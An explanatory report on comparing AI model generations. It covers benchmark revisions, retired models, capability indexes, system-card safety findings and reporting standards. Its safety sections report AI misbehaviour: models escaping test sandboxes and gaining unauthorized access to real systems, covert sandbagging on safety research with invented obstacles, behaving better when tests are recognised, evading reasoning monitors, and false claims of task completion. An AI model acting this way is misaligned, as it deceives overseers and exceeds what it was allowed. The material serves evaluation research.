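In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 60 points, and in September its successor, Fable 5.1, shared the lead with 53. Artificial Analysis (2026) used version 4.1 of its index for the first score and the harder version 4.3 for the second. On version 4.3, Fable 5 scored 50, three points lower than Fable 5.1.

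Readers can correct this mistake because Artificial Analysis ran both Fable models on the newer version. Often nobody has run both models on the same version, and outsiders can no longer do so once the developer withdraws the old model.

### Why benchmarks change

A benchmark can separate two models only while both score in the middle of its range, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. Models now pass through that range so quickly that many benchmarks are useful for only a year or two. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, from its index in June 2026 and GPQA-Diamond in September, both because of saturation.

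Benchmark makers also correct mistakes. In May 2026, the Terminal-Bench team fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine of the 28 depended on outside software that had since changed, and eight gave agents too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match the tests, such as a task that asked for a query in one database language and checked for another. After the fixes, the same Claude Opus 4.6 model scored 12.1% higher in the Claude Code harness.

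Humanity's Last Exam was designed to stay hard, and a $500,000 prize pool was offered to attract questions from nearly 1,000 experts. The research organization FutureHouse later found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder. Artificial Analysis now lists the exam as a legacy test and uses HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Scores on HLE-Diamond can't be compared directly with scores on the original exam.

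OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified because of faulty tasks as well as memorized solutions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. For instance, some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

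If no honest solution could pass these roughly 82 tasks, which make up 16% of the benchmark, the highest legitimate score would be around 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and saw signs that the model remembered details of the real fixes. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6 points by which the best score had risen in the previous six months. Small gains near the top of the scale are therefore almost worthless as evidence, although this doesn't prove that memory produced the whole rise.

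OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. A developer that switches gets a better test, but it can't compare its new models with its older ones unless it reruns the older ones on SWE-bench Pro.

### Retired models and preserved weights

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Requests to a retired model fail. Claude Opus 4.1 was available for exactly a year, until August 5, 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 14 months, until November 30. These dates apply to the platforms Anthropic runs. Amazon and Google set their own dates, so a model may last longer on their services.

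Anthropic withdrew Claude Opus 4 from its platforms in June 2026, before Terminal-Bench 3.0 came out. Outsiders who relied on those platforms could therefore never compare it with Opus 5 on version 3.0 or 4.0. Anthropic lists the loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retiring models.

Providers can also withdraw settings. Anthropic's newest API version, from October 2026, rejects any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k, and earlier versions reject unusual values for Claude 4.7 and later models. A tester who ran an old Claude model at temperature zero can't run a new one at that setting. To match the conditions, the tester has to rerun the old model at the default setting while it is still available.

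In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised this as more than other labs had done but noted that outsiders still needed some form of access. Anthropic withdraws models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in line with their number.

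Claude Opus 3 is the one exception so far. Anthropic retired it in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app, and to others through the API on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company says it intends to grant such requests liberally but doesn't commit to doing the same for other models.

Anthropic could use preserved weights to run a retired model on a new benchmark and publish the score for comparison, but it has not promised to do this. Anyone who kept a copy of an open-weight model can run the same test without the developer's help.

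### Running both models on the new test

The best remedy is to run both the old and new models on the new benchmark. Epoch AI did something similar on February 12, 2026, when it changed how it ran SWE-bench Verified but kept the tasks. It upgraded the harness, environments and token limits, then reran key models, whose scores rose significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

By default, Epoch AI's chart now leaves out results from before the upgrade. This prevents readers from mixing scores from the two methods, but it also shortens the series because Epoch AI reran only some models. It could no longer get Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, which had retired the model the previous October. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week after the upgrade.

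A rerun makes one tester's scores consistent with each other, but not with anyone else's. The blog gu-log reports that GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch AI's setup and 76.3% in OpenAI's report. Epoch AI has since made three smaller updates to its method and recorded for each that it expected no effect on existing scores. Such a note takes little effort to write and saves readers from guessing whether a new version affects those scores.

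When only the marking has changed, testers can regrade saved work instead of rerunning the model. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has stored the files that agents produce and graded them in a separate environment, so the team can apply corrected tests to those files even if the model no longer exists. Similarly, a tester who had kept an old model's answers to Humanity's Last Exam could mark them against the current key for any question worded identically in HLE-Diamond. Reworded questions would need a new run.

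Rescaling is a rougher substitute. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, a set of very hard mathematics questions. In its own index, it rescales scores from that version so that the highest possible score counts as 100%, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. If only 57% of the problems can be answered correctly, a raw score of 40% becomes 40/57, or about 70%. This works as long as no model gets credit on a faulty problem, for example by making the same mistake as the answer key. Where a model has scores on both versions, Epoch AI uses only the newer one.

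### Keeping a test unchanged

A developer can avoid converting scores between tests by running the same test on several generations. Artificial Analysis held back changes to its index during a run of major launches in 2026 and planned to keep running IFBench on new models after removing it from the index. Even a saturated test can reveal a decline. If a new model scores 85% where its predecessor scored 97%, the model or the test has a problem.

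Besides the growing risk of contamination, an old test may change without anyone editing it. The Terminal-Bench team had fixed the software packages for version 2.0 in advance, but the tasks could still reach the internet, so outside changes broke nine of them. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without network access to prevent cheating, which also protects against this sort of drift.

Terminal-Bench now updates its tasks continuously. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks and repaired 19. Two of the eight were saturated, meaning that every current model solved them in all five attempts. Removing saturated tasks lowers scores slightly even if the models stay the same. A developer who wants a long series of comparable results could keep reporting scores on the tasks that an update leaves unchanged. That wasn't possible between 3.0 and 4.0, because the team changed the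 time limit for every task.

### Linking two tests through bridge models

When nobody can run the old model on the new test, the remaining option is to compare through a bridge model, which has scores on both the old and new tests. Terminal-Bench published scores for six such models when it introduced version 3.0.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
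| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

Scores fall from version 2.1 of the benchmark to version 3.0 by between 50 points, for Fable 5, and 61.5 points, for Grok 4.5, which drops from second place to fourth. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grows from 4.9 points to 12.7 because the older version had too few hard tasks to show the difference.

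Statisticians in educational testing face the same problem when students sit different exams. Their usual solution, item response theory, places test-takers and tests on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to AI models. Its formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The index relates a model's ability to its expected benchmark score with a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, but to go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

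In the simplest case, both tests have a slope of 1 and the old one has a difficulty of 0. Rearranging the formula gives ability − difficulty = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score. Suppose a bridge model scores 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one, and a successor that has taken only the new test scores 73%. The right-hand column shows the same calculation if the bridge model should have scored 37% on the new test.

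| Step | Bridge at 27% | Bridge at 37% |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge model's ability, from its 88% on the old test | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Its ability minus the new test's difficulty | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Difficulty of the new test | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Successor's ability minus that difficulty, from its 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Successor's ability | 4.0 | 3.5 |

An error of 10 points in one run lowers the successor's estimated ability by half a unit and cuts its lead over the bridge model by a quarter. Every later model scored on the new test has the same half-unit error, so those models can still be compared with each other, but not reliably with models scored only on the old test. A weak harness or a short time limit could easily lower a model's score by 10 points. If the tester didn't record the setup and the developer has since retired the bridge model, nobody can find out which column is right.

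Bridge models work best when they score near the middle of both tests. With a slope of 1, the difference between 50% and 51% is 0.04 units of ability, while the difference between 98% and 99% is 0.7. Two or three lucky answers on a saturated test can therefore shift the link between the two tests. Testers should run bridge models on the replacement before the old test saturates.

Using more than one bridge model also helps, as it does with the Terminal-Bench scores. Suppose a retired model scored 80% on version 2.1. If both versions had a slope of 1, using only Fable 5 as the bridge would predict a score of 28% on version 3.0, and using only GPT-5.6 Luna would predict 18%. The predictions differ because the slopes aren't equal. A line fitted through all six models predicts 23% and suggests that version 3.0 is about twice as steep, which can't be estimated from a single bridge model. Even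 23% may be a little high, since the three models that scored 78–79% on version 2.1 scored between 18% and 21% on version 3.0.

### How the index is built

Epoch AI fits the abilities of 264 models and the difficulties and slopes of 59 benchmarks together, and publishes a 90% interval for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range provide little information about ability. With so many links between tests, one bad run distorts the results much less than in the example above.

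The unit on Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to these two. Anthropic no longer offers Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so testers can't easily run it on new benchmarks, and its distance from 2026 models depends on chains of bridge models, which have been tested on both older and newer benchmarks.

For each benchmark, Epoch AI uses the model's highest score across reasoning effort settings and serving providers. The index is therefore closest to measuring the best performance a model can reach, which may not match what a customer gets at medium effort. A model's index score can also change without any new tests of that model, because new results for other models alter the whole fit, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. A comparison of two generations should therefore use index scores from the same day.

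Two indexes built with the same formula may not be comparable either. Anthropic's internal version of the ECI relies mostly on private benchmarks. Few results connect those benchmarks with the public ones, so its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*.

### Objections to a single scale

Ho and colleagues agree with the many critics who say that no single number can describe what a model can do. In their full paper, for example, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, an image-based test, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The researchers chose one number for simplicity, and they defend that choice because the number's predictions explained 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But if a new model improved mainly at coding,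 the index could understate the gain for programmers and overstate it for other users.

*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from a group at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces a single capability scale with four: abstract puzzles, science, agent work and older question-answering tests. It predicts left-out results much better than a single scale does. But the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different scales. They added an assumption that each release in a model family probably improves on the one before. The data can outweigh this assumption, but where data are scarce, the index partly assumes that a new generation is better.

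A deeper objection is that the size of the gaps between models depends on the choice of curve. The logistic curve counts a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%, on every benchmark. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that nothing in the data requires this. Lewis accepts that the models would stay in roughly the same order under a different curve, since ECI scores and simple ranks have a correlation of about 0.97.

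Lewis worries more about the benchmarks themselves, because their makers design them to separate the models available at the time. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, small improvements would still produce large jumps in scores, and the index might show steady progress. The formula can distinguish such a slowdown from steady progress only by assuming that all benchmarks share the same curve apart from their difficulty and slope. Lewis doubts this assumption for tests as different as chess puzzles and programming.

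Ho and colleagues' scale has some outside support. It correlates strongly (R² = 0.85) with the time horizons measured by METR, an independent evaluator, which reflect how long a task takes a human expert. Both measures show faster progress from 2024. Lewis replies that they could share the same distortion. Epoch AI has since added METR's results to the index, so agreement between them is now weaker evidence than it was in 2025.

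Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain on the index should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but it doesn't claim that usefulness or economic value rises in proportion. It also acknowledges that developers can raise their scores by training for particular benchmarks. It relies on its own tests and on independent leaderboards to limit cherry-picking, since both publish bad results as well as good ones.

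The index is reasonable evidence that a model released in 2026 is more capable than one from 2024, even if they share no benchmark. It is much weaker evidence that the latest improvement was bigger than the previous one, because that depends on the disputed gaps. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests putting sample outputs from both models side by side to show readers how much better the new one is. For a retired model, this is possible only if someone saved its outputs before it was withdrawn.

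## Comparing safety findings between system cards

Safety claims are harder to compare across model generations than capability scores. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date, meaning that its behavior came closest to what the company intends. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low. In September, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the successor model beat every earlier model on the audit behind the alignment claim. Yet Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5.5 as low, one step worse than very low.

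The two ratings are compatible because the audit scores a model's behavior in thousands of simulated scenarios, while the risk rating also depends on what Anthropic thinks it may have missed. But readers have little way to check either rating. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark such as Terminal-Bench, whereas developers keep many of their safety tests private and revise them between releases. Developers also reword their risk thresholds, sometimes test a variant of the model with less safety training, and rely on judgment for the final verdict.

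Outside testing fills only part of this gap. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and studied how much the model could speed up AI research. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment or verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

### Three findings on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

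The system card for Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long, so many readers will read only the executive summary. The table shows how well the summaries and general rules in the two cards support a comparison of three findings.

| | Harmless answers to single requests | Refusal of malicious requests to agents | Threshold for novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | High | Agent tests overall as good as Opus 4.8 or better | Not crossed |
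| Opus 5.5 | Slightly lower than Opus 5 | Lowest rate of the models tested | Not crossed |
| Same test? | Probably, part of a standard set | Probably, in Claude Code and computer use | No, more human testing for Opus 5.5 |
| Same variant? | Probably the final model | Probably the final model | Not stated |
| Same safeguards? | Not stated | Possibly not | No, broader for Opus 5.5 at release |
| Same threshold text? | No threshold | No threshold | Possibly not |

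The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests that a model handles without giving harmful help. It is the easiest of the three to compare, because Anthropic directly states that the rate for Opus 5.5 was "slightly lower" than for Opus 5 and attributes the decline mainly to requests about illegal substances. But when rates are close to 100%, a slight drop can be a large proportional increase in harmful answers. A fall from 99% to 98%, for example, doubles the number. Readers need the rates and the number of requests to judge whether the change matters and whether chance could explain it.

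Readers also need to know what instructions the model had. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5's safety results improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations.

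The result for agents is harder to interpret. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without the additional safeguards it uses in production, whereas tests in the Opus 5 card include safeguards unless the card specifies otherwise. But Anthropic describes the helpful-only version in the same passage as having no safeguards, so "safeguards" may refer to safety training and not to the separate classifiers that screen requests. If the term includes the classifiers, comparing the refusal rates in the two cards would make the new model look worse than it is. The ranking within the Opus 5.5 card is more reliable, as long as Anthropic tested all the models in it under the same conditions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) points out that the choice of harness can also change safety results greatly.

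Opus 5.5 also helped with benign and dual-use security tasks (those with both defensive and offensive uses) more often than any other model in the test. A hypothetical example shows why the refusal rate and the rate of help both matter. Suppose testers give each of two models 100 malicious and 100 legitimate requests.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests refused | 90 | 84 |
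| Legitimate requests completed | 80 | 92 |
| Total mistakes | 30 | 24 |

The new model is better at telling the requests apart, but it helps with 16 malicious requests instead of 10. Whether that makes it less safe depends on how harmful the six extra cases are and whether the production safeguards would stop them.

### The same verdict on different evidence

For the third finding, Anthropic uses a threshold called CB-2. A model crosses it if it can substitute for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that neither Opus 5 nor Opus 5.5 crosses it, but much of the basis for that conclusion changed between the two models.

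For Opus 5, Anthropic listed only automated tests in this area. The model did about as well on them as Mythos 5, but Anthropic cited other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger. Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 and found only modest differences. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Each verdict therefore depends on an earlier verdict about a Mythos model, so someone who wants to know how much more dangerous Opus 5.5 is than Opus 5 has to read the Mythos cards as well.

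Anthropic released Opus 5 with the same protections as Opus 4.8, but released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A reader who looked only at the verdict would miss this sign of greater caution.

The definition of the threshold may also have changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a move from simpler statements to more specific ones. The Opus 5 card came out in July, before the report, and the Opus 5.5 card in September, after it, so a reader should check that the full definitions match before comparing the two verdicts. Ideally, a developer that rewords a threshold would also apply the new wording to the previous model.

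Even with fixed wording, it can be unclear what result would change the verdict. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic had teams work on research scenarios with the model's help for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how novel its ideas were. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2 either.

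In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear how high the numbers would have to go. Mowshowitz thinks such verdicts come down to an overall impression of the data, and that most of them turn out well. The complaint is fair, because if 15 days isn't enough, a reader can't tell whether 30 would be, or whether the feasibility score is what counts.

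Mowshowitz also disputes the verdict on whether Mythos 5.2 automates AI research. For Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model did not cross its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. For Opus 5.5, it gave a number, reporting that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of development. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated by November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. An estimate that close to two can support either verdict, depending on how much weight the assessor gives to the upper end of the range.

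A developer may reach no conclusion even when a score falls within a threshold range. Anthropic tests whether models can plan and run a simulated influence campaign, using the helpful-only variant because the fully trained model refuses. In July, the helpful-only Opus 5 was far from able to run such a campaign on its own. In September, the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but they would have been more convincing if Anthropic had raised them before it saw the score.

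### From "very low" to "low" alignment risk

Anthropic moved its alignment rating from very low to low in its August risk report and used the new rating in the September 1 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It explained in the card that the change reflected greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic made one of those disclosures itself on July 30, six days after it published the Opus 5 card. OpenAI had revealed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, so Anthropic searched its own test records. It found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes them.

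All this happened before Anthropic released Fable 5.1, so the worse rating is mostly a correction to what the company believed about its models in general. It isn't evidence that Fable 5.1 is more dangerous than Opus 5. If Anthropic had published the Opus 5 card a few weeks later, it might well have rated that model's risk as low too.

The label can also stay the same while the risk rises. In June, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Sonnet 5 as very low, but added that it was higher than for previous Sonnet models. With so few categories, a label is a poor measure of change between generations. Risk reports are a better source because each one covers all of Anthropic's models at the time of publication. Two ratings from the same report are at least based on the same knowledge of past incidents.

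"Most aligned" has a different weakness, because it combines many kinds of behavior. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior. It was more willing to cooperate with misuse and to accept a user's unverifiable claim of authorization. But it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or to falsely claim it had finished a task. A company that lets agents edit its own software might reasonably prefer Mythos 5.1, while one that offers a chatbot to the public might prefer Opus 5.

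For Opus 5.5, Anthropic broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. The additions are sensible, especially after July. But if any of them affect the audit score, "best to date" is a fair claim only if Anthropic also ran the older models on the new scenarios.

### How evaluation awareness can make a successor look safer

If a newer model recognizes tests more often than its predecessor, and behaves better when it does, its results can improve even though its behavior outside of tests stays the same. Let *a* be the share of test scenarios that the model recognizes, *r* its rate of misbehavior in those scenarios, and *u* its rate in the others. The test then measures

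measured misbehavior = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

Suppose two models both misbehave in 1% of the scenarios they recognize and in 10% of those they don't.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios recognized as tests | 20% | 70% |
| Misbehavior when it recognizes the test | 1% | 1% |
| Misbehavior when it doesn't | 10% | 10% |
| Measured misbehavior | 8.2% | 3.7% |

The measured rate falls by more than half, so a developer could announce that the newer model is its most aligned yet. But both models would misbehave 10% of the time in real use, where neither classifies its situation as a test.

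OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, shows how this can complicate a comparison. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. According to the system card, as quoted in a review by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing it was being tested.

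If awareness improves a model's behavior, an increase in awareness should have raised the scores. Unchanged scores could then mean that the model behaves somewhat worse when it doesn't notice the test, or that awareness made no difference to these tests. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which, and the same uncertainty applies to the gain in the office simulations.

A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so visible signs of test awareness are an incomplete measure. GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A successor that mentions tests less often may therefore be less aware of them, or just less likely to say so.

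A card should therefore give the share of test runs with signs of evaluation awareness for both generations, counted by the same method, and report misbehavior separately for runs with and without such signs. The scenarios a model fails to recognize may differ from the rest in other ways, so this comparison is imperfect. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity for signs of awareness that don't appear in the text. Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 include analyses of model internals in their sections on how reliable the alignment assessment is. In its August risk report, Anthropic says one limitation of its risk assessment is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

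Monitoring real use is another check, because there is no test for the model to recognize. For both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses inside the company. One model could do this ten times as often as the other and both could still be under 0.01%. To allow a comparison, Anthropic would need to publish the number of cases and monitored responses for each model, and any changes to the monitor.

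### OpenAI's matched test of covert underperformance

Careful test design can avoid some of these problems. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI examined whether its models do worse work on safety research without admitting it. Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI gave the models matched coding tasks, presented as safety research in one version and capabilities research in the other, and compared the share of graded items they completed.

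| | Presented as capabilities research | Presented as safety research | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | Essentially none |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 16% | About 10% | About 6 points |

A low score on safety research alone might just mean the tasks are hard. Each model's performance on the capabilities version shows its skill on a similar task, so a gap between the two versions suggests a difference in willingness, not skill. This comparison works even if the two models differ in ability. The older model shows no gap, which suggests that the problem is new and that the safety versions weren't simply harder.

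OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with the model's ethical doubts, but did not find the exact cause. It thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The finding is that GPT-6 Astra concealed its reluctance, which is a different problem from being reluctant.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior, which weakens a common reassurance in system cards, that monitoring found no problem. Anthropic, for instance, reports that its monitoring of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Its monitors may be better than OpenAI's, but a matched test on both generations would be stronger evidence.

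### STREAM, a standard for chemical and biological tests

STREAM is a checklist of what developers should report about one kind of safety test, benchmarks that measure a model's chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in 2025 after consulting experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What a report should include |
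|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger in question, the results that would rule it in or out, a sample question and answer |
| Test and grading | Number and type of questions, quality control, who or what graded the answers and how |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, methods used to draw out the best performance |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions |
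| Baseline | Human scores and how testers obtained them, or another comparison and the reason for it |
| Interpretation | Conclusions, what would disprove them, predictions, time allowed for review, disagreements |

No test has to meet all 28, because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for AI graders.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently, and all three then discussed the results. The companies could object before the scores became final.

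The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risks. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. Between them, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria that the researchers counted, so developers could improve their reports a good deal by copying one another. For example, Google gave confidence intervals for a virology test, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for it.

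None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight that the reports lack sample questions, full details of elicitation and conditions that would disprove their conclusions. The missing elicitation details are the most serious gap for comparing generations, because a successor can seem more dangerous only because its testers tried harder. More than a year later, Mowshowitz found that the novel-weapons verdict on Mythos 5.2 also lacked conditions that would disprove it.

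These scores probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is, since Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for their time. The reports also predate the standard, so the developers couldn't have followed it. McCaslin helped write both the standard and the assessment, and Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring required some subjective judgment.

A test's format can hide a gain in a dangerous ability. For example, OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks one correct answer.

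| Version of the virology test | o1 | o3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% | None |
| Identify every correct answer | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

OpenAI's result suggested that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version of the test, which it recommends, and o3 was clearly ahead. The easier version may have been saturated. OpenAI could not have followed the recommendation, which came out after its report, but with a warning about the format, readers would have known not to put much weight on the tie.

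STREAM would help with such cases, but it is a standard for single reports and has no criterion on whether the developer tested the previous model in the same way. Its request for predictions about future performance is useful here, because readers can check an old card's predictions against the results in the next one. The first version also leaves out trials with human participants and red teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model, so it wouldn't apply to the exercise Anthropic ran with Mythos 5.2.

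STREAM lets developers withhold details that could help someone build a weapon. A developer can black out the dangerous parts of a sample question and still show what kind of task it is. If a developer withholds sensitive details, it can have a third party attest to them, and Reed and colleagues count the requirement as met. Publishing a single sample question also exposes little of the test to future training data, which is another concern for developers.

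Most of the checklist can be published without helping an attacker. The model version, the number of questions and runs, the answer format and the active safeguards are of no use to an attacker, and they are most of what a reader needs to compare two generations. Elicitation is harder to document safely, because a prompt that draws out a model's full knowledge of pathogens could work for an attacker too. A statement from an outside reviewer that both generations got equal elicitation effort would be more useful than a partly redacted prompt.

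## Proposed reporting standards

STREAM applies only to chemical and biological tests, and the Harness Card only to agent harnesses. Since 2025, researchers have also proposed several general formats for reporting tests of AI models. None of these general formats has a field for comparing a model with its predecessor, but together they cover much of the information such a comparison needs.

The formats describe different things. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel et al., 2025) proposes a checklist for audits that covers who tested a model, with what access and on what terms. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) proposes a short summary of one model's results on all its benchmarks. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross et al., 2025) proposes a questionnaire about a single benchmark.

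Two newer projects store data that software can search. Batzner and colleagues launched Every Eval Ever in February 2026 to collect test runs in one common file format. The Evaluation Cards that Reuel and colleagues introduced in June combine those files with descriptions of benchmarks and models. (EvalCards and Evaluation Cards are separate projects, despite their names.)

NIST published AI 800-2 as an initial public draft in January 2026. It contains advice on automated benchmark tests but no form to fill in. Reuel and colleagues cite it under the title of an earlier NIST draft on the misuse of AI models, so searching for it by number is more reliable.

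| Proposal | What one document describes | Who fills it in | Can software read it? | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | One audit of a model | Auditors or developers | No | Auditors, regulators, the public |
| EvalCards | One model's results on many benchmarks | Developers | No fixed data format | Developers and users of models |
| Eval Factsheets | One benchmark | The benchmark's makers | No fixed data format, but there is a web form | Researchers choosing a benchmark |
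| Every Eval Ever | One test run | Anyone, often with a conversion program | Yes | Researchers, leaderboard operators |
| Evaluation Cards | A model or benchmark with all its recorded results | Software, from existing databases | Yes | Researchers, developers, policymakers |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Good practice in benchmark testing | Nobody, since it isn't a form | No | Testers and readers of their reports |

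### Forms for people to fill in

An Audit Card has six headings: the auditors' identity, the scope of the test, its methods, access and resources, integrity (how the auditors were chosen and paid) and review. Under each heading, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. These details can explain why test results differ between two generations of a model. For example, an outside tester who had three weeks with the old model and three days with the new one may report fewer problems in the new one only because they had less time.

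Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on these points, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). Access and resources averaged 0.35, and integrity averaged 0.15. Scores also varied widely within one company, as four Google DeepMind documents had overall averages between 0.56 and 1.44.

An EvalCard lists the languages and types of input the developer tested. For each benchmark, it gives the metric, the score and whether the prompt was "zero-shot" (contained no worked examples). It also has space for safety tests and outside risk assessments. Dhar and colleagues used public documents to fill in cards for three models. They found the metric for all 9 capability benchmarks reported for the open model OLMo 2, 5 of the 11 for Qwen3-4B-Base, and none of the 13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

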